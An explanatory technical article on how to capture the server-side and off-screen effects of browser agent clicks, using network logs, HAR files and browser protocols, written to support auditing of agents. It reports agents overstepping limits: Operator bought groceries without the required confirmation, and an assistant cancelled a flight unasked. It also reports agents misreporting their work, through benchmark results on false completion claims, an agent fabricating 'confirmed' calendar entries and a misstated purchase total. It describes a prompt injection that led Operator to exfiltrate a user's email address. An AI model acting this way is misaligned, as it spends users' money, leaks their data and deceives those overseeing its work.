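# Recording the effects of browser agent actions that never appear on screen

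## What can a click change without the screen showing it?

A browser agent is an AI system that operates websites through a browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes an early agent that views pages as screenshots and acts on them using mouse and keyboard actions, so websites don't need a special connection for it. In January 2026, Google launched an agent in Chrome that opens sites and clicks around in them for the user, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

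A browser agent works in a loop. At each step it observes the page, chooses a GUI action, such as a click or keystroke, and carries it out. It then looks at the page again, often with no other way to judge what the action did. But much of what a website does after a click happens on remote computers. A click can move money, delete a record or send an email while the page stays the same. A side effect is a lasting change that a GUI action causes outside the visible page, whether or not anyone intended it.

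Because the screen doesn't show everything a click changes, people testing an agent or investigating a customer's complaint have to look elsewhere for evidence of what the agent did. Some of it is in the browser, some is on the website's servers, and some is with companies the user never dealt with directly, depending on the path the click takes.

### From the click to the server

The model behind an agent produces an instruction, such as "click at these coordinates" or "click element 14". Ordinary software passes the instruction to the browser, often through an automation library such as Playwright or Puppeteer (Meng, Feng and colleagues, *CELLMATE*, 2025). The browser finds the page element at that spot and creates an input event, an internal notice that somebody has pressed it.

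The effect of a click depends on the script that the website's developers attached to the clicked element. The same click may only open a menu, or it may make the script contact the server and have something deleted. Meng and colleagues give the example of an email site, where a click command may open a message or delete it, depending on where it lands. A different screen resolution or a different state of the site can also put another button at the same coordinates. A list of clicks alone is therefore not enough to work out what changed.

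A script communicates with the server by sending a request over HTTP, the web's protocol, and the server returns a response. Each request has an address, a method that names the kind of operation, and often a body containing data. GET fetches something, POST submits data for the server to act on, PUT replaces existing data, PATCH amends it, and DELETE removes it. Developers can break these conventions. The response begins with a three-digit status code. Codes in the 200s indicate success, and those in the 300s send the browser to another address. Codes in the 400s indicate a problem with the request, and those in the 500s indicate a failure on the server.

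Requests are much easier to interpret than clicks. Meng and colleagues give an example from the code-hosting site GitLab, where a POST to the address for SSH keys adds a key to the user's account, whichever button triggered it. (An SSH key is a credential that lets a computer log in without a password.) This matters because an agent can reach the same result by many routes. In a preliminary experiment, the same researchers barred an agent from going directly to the site Hacker News, but it got there by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

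A state-changing request makes the server create, alter, send or delete something. Most pages also send background requests without a click, to check the server for updates every few seconds, save a half-written draft or report usage figures to an analytics company. Some of these requests, such as the one that saves a draft, also change state.

HTTP does not link one request to the next, so a server needs a way to recognise a user who has already logged in. It usually does this with a cookie, a short piece of text that it gives to the browser and the browser sends back with each later request to that site. While the cookie remains valid, the user has a logged-in session, and the server treats any request that includes the cookie as the user's own. An agent working in that browser uses the same session, so if the user logged in an hour ago, the agent can press a refund button without a password.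 Operator kept its cookies between sessions by default. This made Willison (2025) nervous, because users can delete the cookies by hand but easily forget to.

In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs the security company Nametag, said that most retailers verify nothing after a customer logs in and can only assume that the customer is the one buying.

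A click can have further effects after the server replies. Once the server has written a change to its database, it may instruct a payment company, queue an email or notify a warehouse, and each of those systems may start further work. None of this has to pass through the browser.

### An invented example: the refund on order 1042

In this invented example, an agent is working in the back office of an online shop, in a browser where a staff member has logged in. The agent clicks "Refund" on order 1042, and the following happens within five seconds.

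| Time | Event | Where it takes place |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:07.200 | The agent clicks "Refund" on order 1042 | In the page |
| 14:03:07.260 | The page's script sends a POST asking for the refund | From browser to shop server |
| 14:03:07.610 | A response arrives with status 202 and the refund number rf_88 | From shop server to browser |
| 14:03:07.900 | The page sends an autosave POST that has nothing to do with the refund | From browser to shop server |
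| 14:03:09 | The payment provider books 40 dollars | At the payment provider |
| 14:03:12 | The shop emails the customer | From the shop's mail system to the customer |

On the screen, the only change is that the "Refund" button has turned grey.

The status code 202 means the server has accepted the request but may not have carried it out yet. The browser's part in the refund ends when that response arrives. The money moves between the shop's systems and the payment provider a second or two later, and the email goes out after that. A complete recording of the browser's network traffic would contain the POST and the number rf_88, but not the payment or the email.

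It would also contain the autosave POST, which is sent 700 milliseconds after the click. Anyone who matches requests to clicks by time alone may mistake it for a second effect of the "Refund" button.

### Four ways in which the screen falls short

The simplest case is a click after which the page shows little or no change. For example, a script can grey out a button as soon as the agent clicks it, to prevent a second click, and leave it grey whether the server accepts or rejects the refund. Typing can also have effects that don't appear on screen. A script can send the contents of a text box while the agent is still typing, without anyone clicking "Submit".

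Willison describes a February 2025 attack on Operator that Meng and colleagues analyse as prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that an AI system will read. The attacker planted instructions in a public issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss faults in it. The user gave Operator the everyday task of investigating that issue. Operator followed the instructions to Hacker News, where the user was already logged in, and took the private email address from the account. It then leaked the address through a text area to a site the attacker controlled, so the screen needed to show only some text in a box.

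In other cases the effect comes later or in another place, as with the 40 dollars and the customer's email. The delay in the example is a few seconds, but if an agent signs up for a free trial, the first charge may come a month later, when the agent has finished and nobody has the page open. The people who notice the effect may not be the ones who gave the agent its task. In the invented shop, the customer gets an email about the refund, while the staff see only a grey button.

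A page can also mislead in the opposite direction, by showing success before the server has answered. Developers do this on purpose to make the site feel faster. In this technique, called an optimistic update, the script changes the page at once, sends the request, and reverses the change if the server refuses. Suppose the shop's page worked this way and displayed "Refunded" at 14:03:07.210, ten milliseconds after the click. For the next 400 milliseconds, until the server answered, the word would reflect only the developers' expectation that refunds usually go through. If the server then returned an error, the script should remove the word, but a badly written script would leave it there. An agent that took its screenshot before the error arrived and then moved on to another page would wrongly record that the refund had gone through.

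Finally, an effect may stay in the browser. Websites can keep text in local storage, a small store on the user's machine that survives when the page closes. They often use it for drafts, display settings and the contents of a shopping basket. A click on "Export" may also save a file that the page's script has assembled from data already in the page. Writing to local storage and saving an assembled file send no request, so a log of network traffic will have no entry for either. An ordinary download does send a GET request, because the browser has to fetch the file from a server.

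This last case shows a limit of Meng and colleagues' approach. CELLMATE checks HTTP requests because, they argue, every GUI action with a side effect ends in communication with the website's server. That argument is sound for data held on a website's servers, which is what they want to protect. They also assume that the agent can act only within web pages and has no access to local files or browser settings. A full account of what a session changed requires inspecting the browser's storage and download folder as well as HTTP requests. Local storage can affect the server later, since a script may send a stored draft on the next visit, days after it was typed, and the request will then appear next to clicks that did not cause it.

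### Users who learned of it from a charge

Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler learned from his phone what his browser agent had done. In *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), he recounts asking Operator, an agent that acts through its own web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI systems, dates the event to 7 February 2025.

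To compare prices, Operator needed Fowler's logins for grocery delivery services. He did not think at the time about how the logins also gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there. Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, where the minimum order was $20. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to see the final price, but it switched to Instacart. He walked away from the computer while it clicked around. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase on Instacart.

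Fowler pieced together some of what had happened. The eggs cost $13.19, and a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees and 25 cents for a bag brought the total to $31.43. Operator listed the purchase in its own interface afterwards, but gave the total as $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. Fowler thinks this was probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

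Someone watching Operator's browser could have seen the checkout page, but Fowler first learned of the purchase from a card alert, sent by a company that had no part in the browsing session. The alert also pointed to the real charge, while the agent, relying on the page, got the amount wrong.

OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase. The company told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was examining why the agent occasionally failed to ask. When Google launched its agent in Chrome, it gave a similar assurance that the agent would not place an order without the user's permission, according to Slashdot's *Google Says AI Agent Can Now Browse on Users' Behalf* (2026). Such rules make surprise purchases rarer, but Operator broke its rule when it bought the eggs, so a user may still want a record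 that does not depend on the agent following the rules.

The reports from 2026 offer less evidence. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relays complaints that users of an assistant named Instinct posted on X. One user had asked for a flight's cancellation terms, and the assistant reportedly cancelled the flight before showing what that would cost. Another, in Los Angeles, faced a $200 fee over a restaurant booking he had not authorised. These accounts are second-hand. Users reach Instinct by text message and connect it to their credit card and other accounts, and the article does not say whether it used a browser in either case. If it did not, a browser log would not have recorded its actions. The flight case still illustrates a hazard for browser agents, because on many sites the cancellation terms are only a click or two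 away from the cancellation itself.

In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that major American banks were detecting outside AI agents at work in customers' accounts. The customers had usually handed over their login details, and some agents appeared to be acting independently of their users' instructions. Mills relies on unnamed sources, describes no individual transaction and does not say how many of the agents used a browser. A spokesperson for Morgan Stanley, one of the banks in the story, denied that the bank had observed rogue agents on its platforms.

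According to the sources, many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed what an agent did in the account. This is largely because a transfer the customer asked for and one the agent made by mistake can reach the bank as the same request, with the same valid cookie from the logged-in session.

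## How reliable are the screen and the agent's own report as evidence?

Fowler could check Operator's account of the egg purchase against the charge on his card. Researchers who test agents make the same kind of comparison on a larger scale, checking an agent's claim about whether it finished a task against a record the agent did not write. In several of these tests, agents reported success on most of the tasks they failed.

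### A benchmark that keeps its own event log

For *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built six mock websites: a marketplace, a bookstore, a grocery service, a rail ticket office, a hotel search and a document cabinet. Because they wrote the sites themselves, they could make each page send a record to a backend server whenever the application registered a change. Each record is a typed event, with a name from a fixed list and a set of parameters. For example, putting a product in the basket produces a basket_add event with the item's identifier and the quantity. The event does not depend on how the page looks.

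The benchmark has 152 tasks, with 521 success conditions that draw on 19 types of event. One task, to buy an economy ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg, has seven conditions, which cover the two cities, the date, the train, the tariff, the basket and a successful payment. An agent passes only if the log meets all seven, so one that picks the wrong tariff meets six and fails. For quantities, the last event counts, so an agent that adds two units and then a third fails a task that requires two. A program checks the conditions without using an AI model to interpret the result.

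Emelyanov and colleagues wrote 65 of the tasks by hand. The other 87 repeat some of those with a different colour theme or control, such as a typed date instead of a calendar, so one difficult scenario can count several times in the score.

They tested 24 pairs of a model and a harness, the software that shows the model a page, carries out the actions it chooses and ends the run. For each pair they recorded how often the agent signalled that it had finished and how often the event log confirmed it. Six of the pairs show how far the two can diverge:

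| Model | Harness | Declared finished | Confirmed by the log | Declared and confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | OpenManus | 100% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | browser-use | 99.3% | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | OpenHands | 63.8% | 62.5% | 60.5% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | OpenManus | 100% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | OpenHands | 46.1% | 57.2% | 45.4% |
| Fara-1.5-9B | Its own, screenshots only | 57.2% | 63.8% | 49.3% |

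The widest gap between declared and actual completion was 41 percentage points. GPT-5.6-luna with OpenManus declared all 152 tasks finished, but according to the log it had finished only 90.

Some agents made the opposite error and did not report tasks they had completed. Gemini-3.8-flash with OpenHands completed 87 tasks but gave no completion signal for 18 of them. Fara-1.5-9B, which sees only screenshots, did not report 22 of its 97 successes. On a real site this could be the worse error, because a user who isn't told that a purchase went through may send the agent to make it again.

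### Why the gap depends on the harness

GPT-5.6-luna's declarations were 41 points too high in one harness and about one point too high in another. The results differ partly because each harness has its own completion signal. In browser-use, for instance, the model ends a run by choosing an action called "done", and the harness records a completion whether or not the work is complete. With OpenManus, all four models that Emelyanov and colleagues tested declared between 97% and 100% of tasks finished, so the declarations were of little use for telling successes from failures.

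A run that ends in a harness error counts as not completed, even if the agent had already produced every event the task required. The published results don't say how many of these errors occurred, so readers can't tell which agents crashed after doing the work and which didn't notice they had done it. The harnesses also differ in their prompts and in what they show the model. OpenHands supplies only text from the page, while OpenManus usually adds a screenshot. Each pair had a single run. The experiment is good evidence that the harness matters, but it doesn't show which feature is responsible.

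An agent's reports on individual tasks can be wrong even when its total nearly matches the log's. GPT-5.6-luna with OpenHands declared 97 tasks finished and the log showed 95, but only 92 tasks were in both groups. The agent had falsely claimed five successes and failed to report three real ones.

### How an agent comes to report something false

Sometimes the agent's tools confirm only that the click worked. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) describes a test page that waits five seconds after a click before writing to a database. In all three trials, the automation library Playwright reported a normal click while the database was still empty, and the write came later. Playwright worked correctly, since its job was only to click. An agent that treats Playwright's reply as proof of the write will report the write too early.

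*GUI vs. CLI* (2026) found that agents often rely on what the interface displays and declare success without checking that their changes were saved. In one run that *ClawBench* (2026) describes, the agent reported success although its final request was malformed and had changed nothing.

The agent sometimes gives a wrong answer even when the screen is correct. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a case in which the page showed a pending status at the same step in which the agent gave the user its wrong final answer.

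An agent can also create false evidence that supports its own report. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent booking flights said it could see the reservation details, although it had not taken the page snapshot that would have shown them. The booking was incomplete, but the agent then created two real Google Calendar events containing a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed". To a user checking the calendar, these entries would have looked like independent evidence of the booking, although both came from the agent's mistake.

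### Stronger agents fail less often, but still report success

*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) covers 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents worked from screenshots, and a program graded the files they saved. The three best models scored 98%. But across all the models tested, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitations.

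Many of these reports were probably honest mistakes. Artificial Analysis audited the errors of seven models and found that misreading the screen accounted for at least 48% of the points each one lost. A user can reasonably trust most reports from a model that scores 98%, but the reports will seldom show which results are wrong, because an agent that misreads a number usually doesn't detect the mistake.

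*CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 tasks. The stronger one, qwen3.7-plus, solved 290, and 80.7% of its claims of completion were true. UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 113, and 44.9% of its claims were true. Yet UI-TARS-1.5-7B declared failure 142 times, while qwen3.7-plus never did. Two agents are too few to establish a trend, but the system in *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) also reported success in 111 of its 125 failed tasks.

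*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) offers a possible explanation for overclaiming. Training may reward a convincing appearance of completion without reliably checking that the work is complete. On easy tasks, appearing complete and being complete coincide, but on long or tedious ones, claiming completion takes much less effort than doing the work.

### What a typed event can prove

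A typed event is better evidence than an agent's declaration because the agent does not write the event. But developers have to build these events into the site, and an outside investigator may not have access to them.

An event's value as evidence also depends on when the site creates it. If the page in the refund example sent a refund_requested event as soon as the agent clicked, that event would add little to the evidence from the greyed-out button. An event that the shop's server wrote after the payment provider confirmed the transfer would be much stronger evidence.

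WebPageBench does not test for differences between a site's screen and its server. Its sites keep the basket, favourites and login in the browser's own storage, and payments don't go through an outside company, so no shop server can refuse an order after the page has accepted it. The benchmark compares agents' claims with what the mock application registered. The 41-point gap therefore does not estimate how often a real site's screen differs from its server's records.

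The success conditions that Emelyanov and colleagues describe also list only events that must occur, so an agent that bought the right train ticket and also put a novel in the basket could pass. The log would still contain the extra basket_add. Catching such extra actions requires a different kind of test. For example, the 201 tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) check whether the user's request authorised each state-changing step. Another option is to compare the server's data before and after the run.

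### Can another model spot side effects in a recording?

Most websites give testers no event log, so testers often pass a recording of the run to another AI model and ask it to judge what happened. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such judges do. It used 1,302 runs on five existing sets of web tasks, with agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Six experts labelled the runs, recording whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that "could lead to unintended side effects", and whether it had got stuck repeating itself.

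The judges answered the same questions. They received the goal, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the final page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements). The agents and judges were models from early 2025, so their scores do not apply to current models.

Lù and colleagues measured the judges' precision, the share of a judge's positive answers that the experts agreed with. The best AI judge reached 69.8% on task success. On side effects, the judges' precision ranged from 6.6% to 14.1%.

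GPT-4o with the text outline found 91.7% of the runs that the experts had marked for side effects, but most of its flags were false alarms. The published rates imply that the experts marked about 72 of the 1,106 runs in the test set, while GPT-4o flagged roughly 860. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a screenshot had the highest precision, 14.1%, but it missed more than half of the marked runs. Flagging every run would give a precision of 6.5%, so GPT-4o mini with a screenshot, at 6.6%, did about as well as chance.

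GPT-4o mini was worse at finding side effects when it was also shown a screenshot of the final page. From the agent's actions and reasoning alone, it found 76.4% of the marked runs, with a precision of 7.2%. With the screenshot added, it found 31.9%, and its precision fell slightly. One likely reason is that the last page rarely shows what an agent did several pages earlier.

Judges also tended to accept the agent's report. In one run, the user asked for the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart, reported this, and stopped. The GPT-4o judge concluded that the agent had purchased the cereal.

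The expert labels are also limited, because the experts worked mainly from screenshots, although they could open the test site when those were insufficient. The question they answered covered actions that might cause a side effect as well as those that did. If a change left no trace on screen, both the expert and the judge could miss it, and the benchmark would then count the judge's "no" as correct. Neither AgentRewardBench nor WebPageBench sampled people's ordinary use of agents, so neither shows how often unseen effects occur in ordinary use.

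### Judges in 2026

Judges have since improved at deciding whether a task succeeded. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one that picks the most relevant screenshots for each success criterion and checks separately for unrequested actions. In a set of 140 runs, it accepted 1% of the runs that people had judged failures, while an older judge, WebVoyager, accepted 45%. In another set of 106 runs, the rates were 8% and 60%. These rates measure verdicts on the whole task, not on side effects alone.

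People miss things in screenshots as well. When Rosset and colleagues showed human reviewers the judge's reasoning, the reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The researchers also rechecked 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled successful and disputed eight under their own guidelines.

Even newer models have trouble identifying side effects. For *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), people recorded themselves doing pairs of closely related desktop tasks. The researchers then swapped the instructions, so that each recording showed competent work that did not match the request. In 232 of these mismatches, the person had achieved the goal but had also done something unrequested and harmful or risky. GPT-5.5, the best judge of these cases, rejected the recording and identified a side effect as the reason in 24.1% of them.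 When the person had failed to achieve the main goal, it gave the right reason in 77.7% of cases. The 24.1% figure understates how many bad recordings GPT-5.5 caught, because it excludes any it rejected for the wrong reason.

These side effects were visible somewhere in the recordings. In one, a project update went to a Slack channel for the entire staff, which was not part of the instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the recording, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. When a judge received only the instruction and the final screenshot, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good recordings and its accuracy on bad ones) was 49.1%, slightly below the 50% it would get by always giving the same answer.

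In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk, including four types that left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because its input was identical. When the same model checked each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

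Checking what an agent changed takes more than a list of clicks. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports an audit of every state-changing request in more than 5,800 runs by agents that worked through a command line or ready-made tools. The researchers could not do the same for their web agent, because its trace did not show which clicks had submitted a form.

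## What does the browser's own network log record?

The requests missing from that audit had all passed through a browser, which could have recorded them. A browser composes each request before encrypting it and decrypts each response before a page's script can use it, so its network log can hold both in readable form. Chrome's developers built this log for debugging websites. Investigating an agent requires a record of the whole session, which the default settings often don't produce.

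### How Chrome reports a request

Other programs can control Chrome and receive its internal events through the DevTools Protocol. Playwright and Puppeteer use it to drive Chrome, so software that runs an agent in Chrome often already has a connection. The protocol's Network domain covers traffic. When a recording program sends the command `Network.enable` to a tab, Chrome starts sending the program an event at each stage of each request.

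For the refund on order 1042, the main events would look like this:

| Event | When Chrome sends it | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| `requestWillBeSent` | The page is about to send a request | 14:03:07.260, with the method POST, the address, the headers and the posted data |
| `responseReceived` | A response is available | 14:03:07.610, with status 202 and the response headers |
| `loadingFinished` | The whole response has arrived | 14:03:07.612, with the number of bytes received |
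| `loadingFailed` | The request has failed to load | Does not occur |

Each event contains a request number, and the events for the refund all have the same one. This lets the recording program group them even if other requests are in progress.

On many shopping sites, the server responds to a purchase POST by redirecting the browser to a confirmation page, which the browser fetches with a GET. Chrome reports both requests under the same request number and includes the server's response to the POST in the second `requestWillBeSent` event. A program that keeps one record per number would overwrite the record of the purchase with that of the confirmation page.

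The events in the table don't include the response body, which in this case contains the refund number rf_88. The recording program has to fetch the body with another command, `getResponseBody`, which takes the request number. It should do this as soon as loading finishes, because Chrome keeps bodies in a memory buffer of limited size.

Of the four events, only `requestWillBeSent` always has a date and time of day, although `responseReceived` may include the time the response was generated. All four have a timestamp that counts seconds from an arbitrary starting point and keeps increasing steadily even if the computer corrects its clock. To date a response that lacks its own time, the program subtracts the request's timestamp from the response's and adds the difference to the time of the request. For example, if the refund's request was sent at 14:03:07.260 with the timestamp 5210.400, and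 its response has the timestamp 5210.750, the response came 0.350 seconds later, at 14:03:07.610.

These events prove less than their names suggest. `requestWillBeSent` shows only that the page was about to send a request, which Chrome may still block or answer from a cache. `loadingFailed` can appear even when the server has acted on the request. If the connection drops after the server receives the refund request, the browser records a failure, but the customer may still get the money.

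The same can happen when a page sends a request to another site. Browsers normally stop a script from reading another site's response unless that site allows it. Chrome may then report a failure with no `responseReceived` event, although the other site's server received the request and answered it. The `responseReceivedExtraInfo` event can still supply the status code, so a recorder should keep that event too.

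### How the events become a HAR file

A HAR file (HTTP Archive) lists the requests and responses of a browser session in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. Jan Odvarko wrote the specification, and Chrome's exports still follow version 1.2. The file has a list of pages and a list of entries, with one request and its response in each entry. A shortened entry for the refund might read:

```json
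{
  "pageref": "page_3",
  "startedDateTime": "2026-12-03T14:03:07.260Z",
  "time": 352,
  "_resourceType": "fetch",
  "_initiator": { "type": "script" },
  "request": {
    "method": "POST",
    "url": "https://shop.example/api/orders/1042/refund",
    "headers": [
      { "name": "content-type", "value": "application/json" }
    ],
    "postData": {
      "mimeType": "application/json",
      "text": "{\"amount\": 40, \"currency\": \"USD\"}"
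    }
  },
  "response": {
    "status": 202,
    "headers": [
      { "name": "content-type", "value": "application/json" }
    ],
    "content": {
      "mimeType": "application/json",
      "text": "{\"refund\": \"rf_88\", \"state\": \"pending\"}"
    }
  }
}
```

The `startedDateTime` field gives the start time, which in Chromium's export code is the moment when the page issued the request. The request may then wait in a queue or for a connection, and a separate `timings` field gives the length of each delay. Under the W3C draft of the format, exporters should preferably sort entries by start time, but the reading program is responsible for checking the order. Entries may therefore be out of order, and an analyst should sort them before looking for what followed a click.

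The method and address identify the operation and, on this site, the order. Many sites use one address for every operation, and on those sites only the posted data distinguishes a refund from a search. In this entry, the amount, 40 dollars, appears only in `postData`. The headers give the format of the data and may contain identifiers that the server also logs. Since version 130, Chrome has left cookies and authorization headers out of its exports by default, according to Adobe's *How to generate a HAR file*.

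Neither the 202 status nor the word "pending" in the response body shows whether the refund went through. The body also contains rf_88, the most useful value in the entry, because the shop's staff can look it up in their own system. If an export kept the status but dropped the body, they would have to search by time and amount.

`pageref` links the entry to a page load rather than to a specific click. Many sites load one page and then redraw it with scripts as the user moves around. An agent could issue fifty refunds in a back-office site built this way, and all fifty entries would have the same `pageref`.

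Fields whose names begin with an underscore, such as `_initiator` (what started the request), are additions to the HAR standard, and each tool has its own. Chromium's export code also drops some of the data the protocol provides, including the request number and the flag for whether a user gesture started the request, both of which help trace a request to a click. Anyone planning to trace requests to clicks should save the original events as well as the HAR file.

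### Ways to capture the traffic

An investigator can get the log in several ways, which differ in how much of the browser they cover and when they write to disk.

| Method | Traffic covered | Posted data | When it reaches the disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export from developer tools | One tab, while the tools are open | Yes | When the user exports it |
| HAR recording in Playwright | All tabs in one browser context | Yes | When recording ends |
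| Original DevTools Protocol events | Whatever the recording program attaches to | Yes, within size limits | As soon as the program writes it |
| Chrome's net-export log | The whole browser | No | During recording |
| WebDriver BiDi | All tabs, or chosen ones | Only with a data collector | As soon as the program writes it |

Exporting the log from the developer tools requires no programming. The steps for Chrome, according to Duende Software's *Export HAR Files for Analyzing Client-Side Interactions*, are to open the tools, select the Network tab, tick "Preserve log", repeat the actions and export the file. Without "Preserve log", Chrome clears the list when the tab moves to a new page, as it often does just after a purchase. The method suits faults that someone can reproduce, but it is much less useful after an unexpected refund, because recording it would mean issuing the refund again.

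For planned tests, an automation library is more convenient. Playwright can record a HAR file for a browser context, an isolated profile with its own cookies and tabs. According to Playwright's *release notes*, two newer commands, `tracing.startHar()` and `tracing.stopHar()`, can also start and stop the recording partway through a session. Some options can leave useful data out of the recording. Setting `content` to "omit" discards response bodies, and would lose rf_88. Setting `mode` to "minimal" keeps only what Playwright needs to replay the traffic, and drops timings and page references. A `urlFilter` limited to the shop's address would leave out a request that the page sent directly to a payment company.

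Chrome's net-export log works at a lower level, in the part of the browser that handles network connections. As *capture network logs from edge and chrome* (2020) explains, a user opens `about://net-export`, chooses a file and starts logging to disk. The log covers the whole browser but omits request bodies, even with the option to include raw bytes. For the refund, it would show a POST to the address for order 1042 and a 202 status, but not the 40-dollar amount. The log is therefore better for checking that a HAR file isn't missing any requests than for replacing it.

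The DevTools Protocol is specific to Chrome and browsers built on the same code. W3C's *WebDriver BiDi* (2026), a working draft dated 29 June, defines an equivalent for all browsers. WebDriver BiDi has five network events: `beforeRequestSent`, `responseStarted`, `responseCompleted`, `fetchError` and `authRequired`, which fires when a server asks for a login. It handles redirects more clearly than Chrome's protocol. A redirected request keeps its identifier, but each event also has a redirect count, which makes it easy to tell a POST from the GET that follows it. Each event also has a UTC timestamp.

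BiDi's events do not include bodies. To get them, a program must set up a data collector beforehand, with a maximum size for each body, and then request each body by its identifier. Browser support for data collectors is uneven. In November 2025, Moura (2025) opened *Implement the network.addDataCollector command*, a request to add the command to WebKit, Safari's engine.

All of these methods require access to the browser the agent uses. With an agent built into a consumer browser, the user may have only the developer tools and net-export. Operator ran in a browser on OpenAI's computers, so Fowler's own machine had no network log of the egg purchase.

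### WebSocket messages

A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that the page and the server can exchange messages without a new HTTP request for each one. Chat services and shared documents use WebSockets heavily. If the invented shop sent refund requests over a WebSocket, the log would show no POST for the refund, only the request that opened the connection, perhaps an hour before the click.

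The HAR specification provides no way to encode WebSocket messages (ericlaw, *The Sad State of HAR*, 2015), so browser and tool developers have had to add their own. Chrome puts the messages in a field named `_webSocketMessages`, with the direction, time and content of each. Playwright's HAR files lacked them until June 2026, when its maintainers merged dcrousso's *feat(har): include WebSocket in .har* (2026). An older installation will silently leave them out until it is updated. A Mozilla bug report about the missing messages in Firefox was still open after six years, although a developer had a patch in progress.

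A program that listens to the DevTools Protocol directly can save the `webSocketFrameSent` and `webSocketFrameReceived` events, which contain the full messages. None of BiDi's five events covers WebSocket messages.

The gap is larger for WebTransport, a newer kind of open connection. Chromium's definition has events for when a connection opens, completes its handshake and closes, but none for the data that passes through it, and no setting in the Network domain recovers that data.

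### Requests from service workers and closing pages

A service worker is a script that a website installs in the browser and that runs separately from any page. It can intercept the page's requests and answer them from a local store. It can also send its own requests, for example to submit a form that the user filled in while offline. An agent's click can therefore cause the service worker, rather than the page, to send a state-changing request, possibly after the page has closed.

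A recorder attached only to the page can miss such a request, so it has to attach to the worker as well. Playwright now does this automatically, but only in Chromium-based browsers and only if the environment variable `PLAYWRIGHT_DISABLE_SERVICE_WORKER_NETWORK` isn't set. The net-export log includes requests that a worker sends to the network but omits those it answers locally. In BiDi, a program should subscribe to events from the whole browser instead of selected tabs. It still won't get the bodies, because under the W3C draft the browser discards collected data that doesn't belong to a tab.

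Recording both the page and the worker can create duplicate entries. If the worker passes on the page's refund request, the log may contain one entry for the page's request to the worker and another for the worker's request to the server. An analyst counting POSTs would then count two refunds when the shop made only one. Chrome's HAR files mark responses delivered through a worker with the field `_fetchedViaServiceWorker`.

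The DevTools Protocol also has a command, `setBypassServiceWorker`, that sends the page's requests straight to the network. Using it simplifies the log but changes how the site works, so it is better suited to tests than to investigating what a site normally does.

Pages can also send data as they close. A script can use the `sendBeacon` function or the `keepalive` option to have the browser finish sending a small request after the page has gone. Sites mostly use these for analytics, but they can also save a user's last edits this way. The risk of missing these requests is high with agents, because the software often closes the tab as soon as the agent says it has finished.

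Chromium's definition doesn't specify whether a recorder attached to a tab still receives events for a request that outlives the tab, so it is safer for the software to send the tab to a blank page, keep recording for a few seconds and only then close it. In the developer tools, "Preserve log" keeps earlier entries when the tab moves to the blank page. Net-export needs only its own tab to stay open, so it should still show the address of a request that outlives the page's tab, though not what the page sent.

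### Long and binary bodies

When posted data is too long, Chrome leaves it out of the `requestWillBeSent` event but still sets the `hasPostData` flag to show that the request had some. The recorder can raise the limit with the `maxPostDataSize` setting or fetch the data separately with `getRequestPostData`. A recorder that doesn't check the flag may store a long email as a POST with an empty body.

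Uploaded files are harder to recover. Web forms usually send them in a format called multipart, which combines files and text fields in one request, and `getRequestPostData` returns the text without the files. If an agent attaches the wrong contract to a message, the log may show that it uploaded something, but an investigator will need a copy of the file from the agent's computer or the service to know what was in it.

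ericlaw writes that the HAR format has no specified way to encode binary request bodies, and in 2020 Bob van der Linden pointed out in the discussion group *HTTP Archive Specification* that it didn't explicitly mention multipart data either. According to a comment in Chromium's export code, Chrome decodes posted data as UTF-8 text, whatever type the page declared. Data in another encoding can come out garbled, and the recorded size will be wrong. The protocol has an experimental field, `postDataEntries`, that holds the data as bytes, so a recorder should save that field if binary data matters.

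Chrome normally keeps response bodies in the process that displays the page, and may discard them when the tab moves to another site. If an agent pays on one site and is then redirected to another, the payment company's reply could be gone before the recorder retrieves it. An experimental setting, `enableDurableMessages`, stores the bodies outside that process so that they remain available after the move. It is off by default and works only if the recorder also sets `maxTotalBufferSize`.

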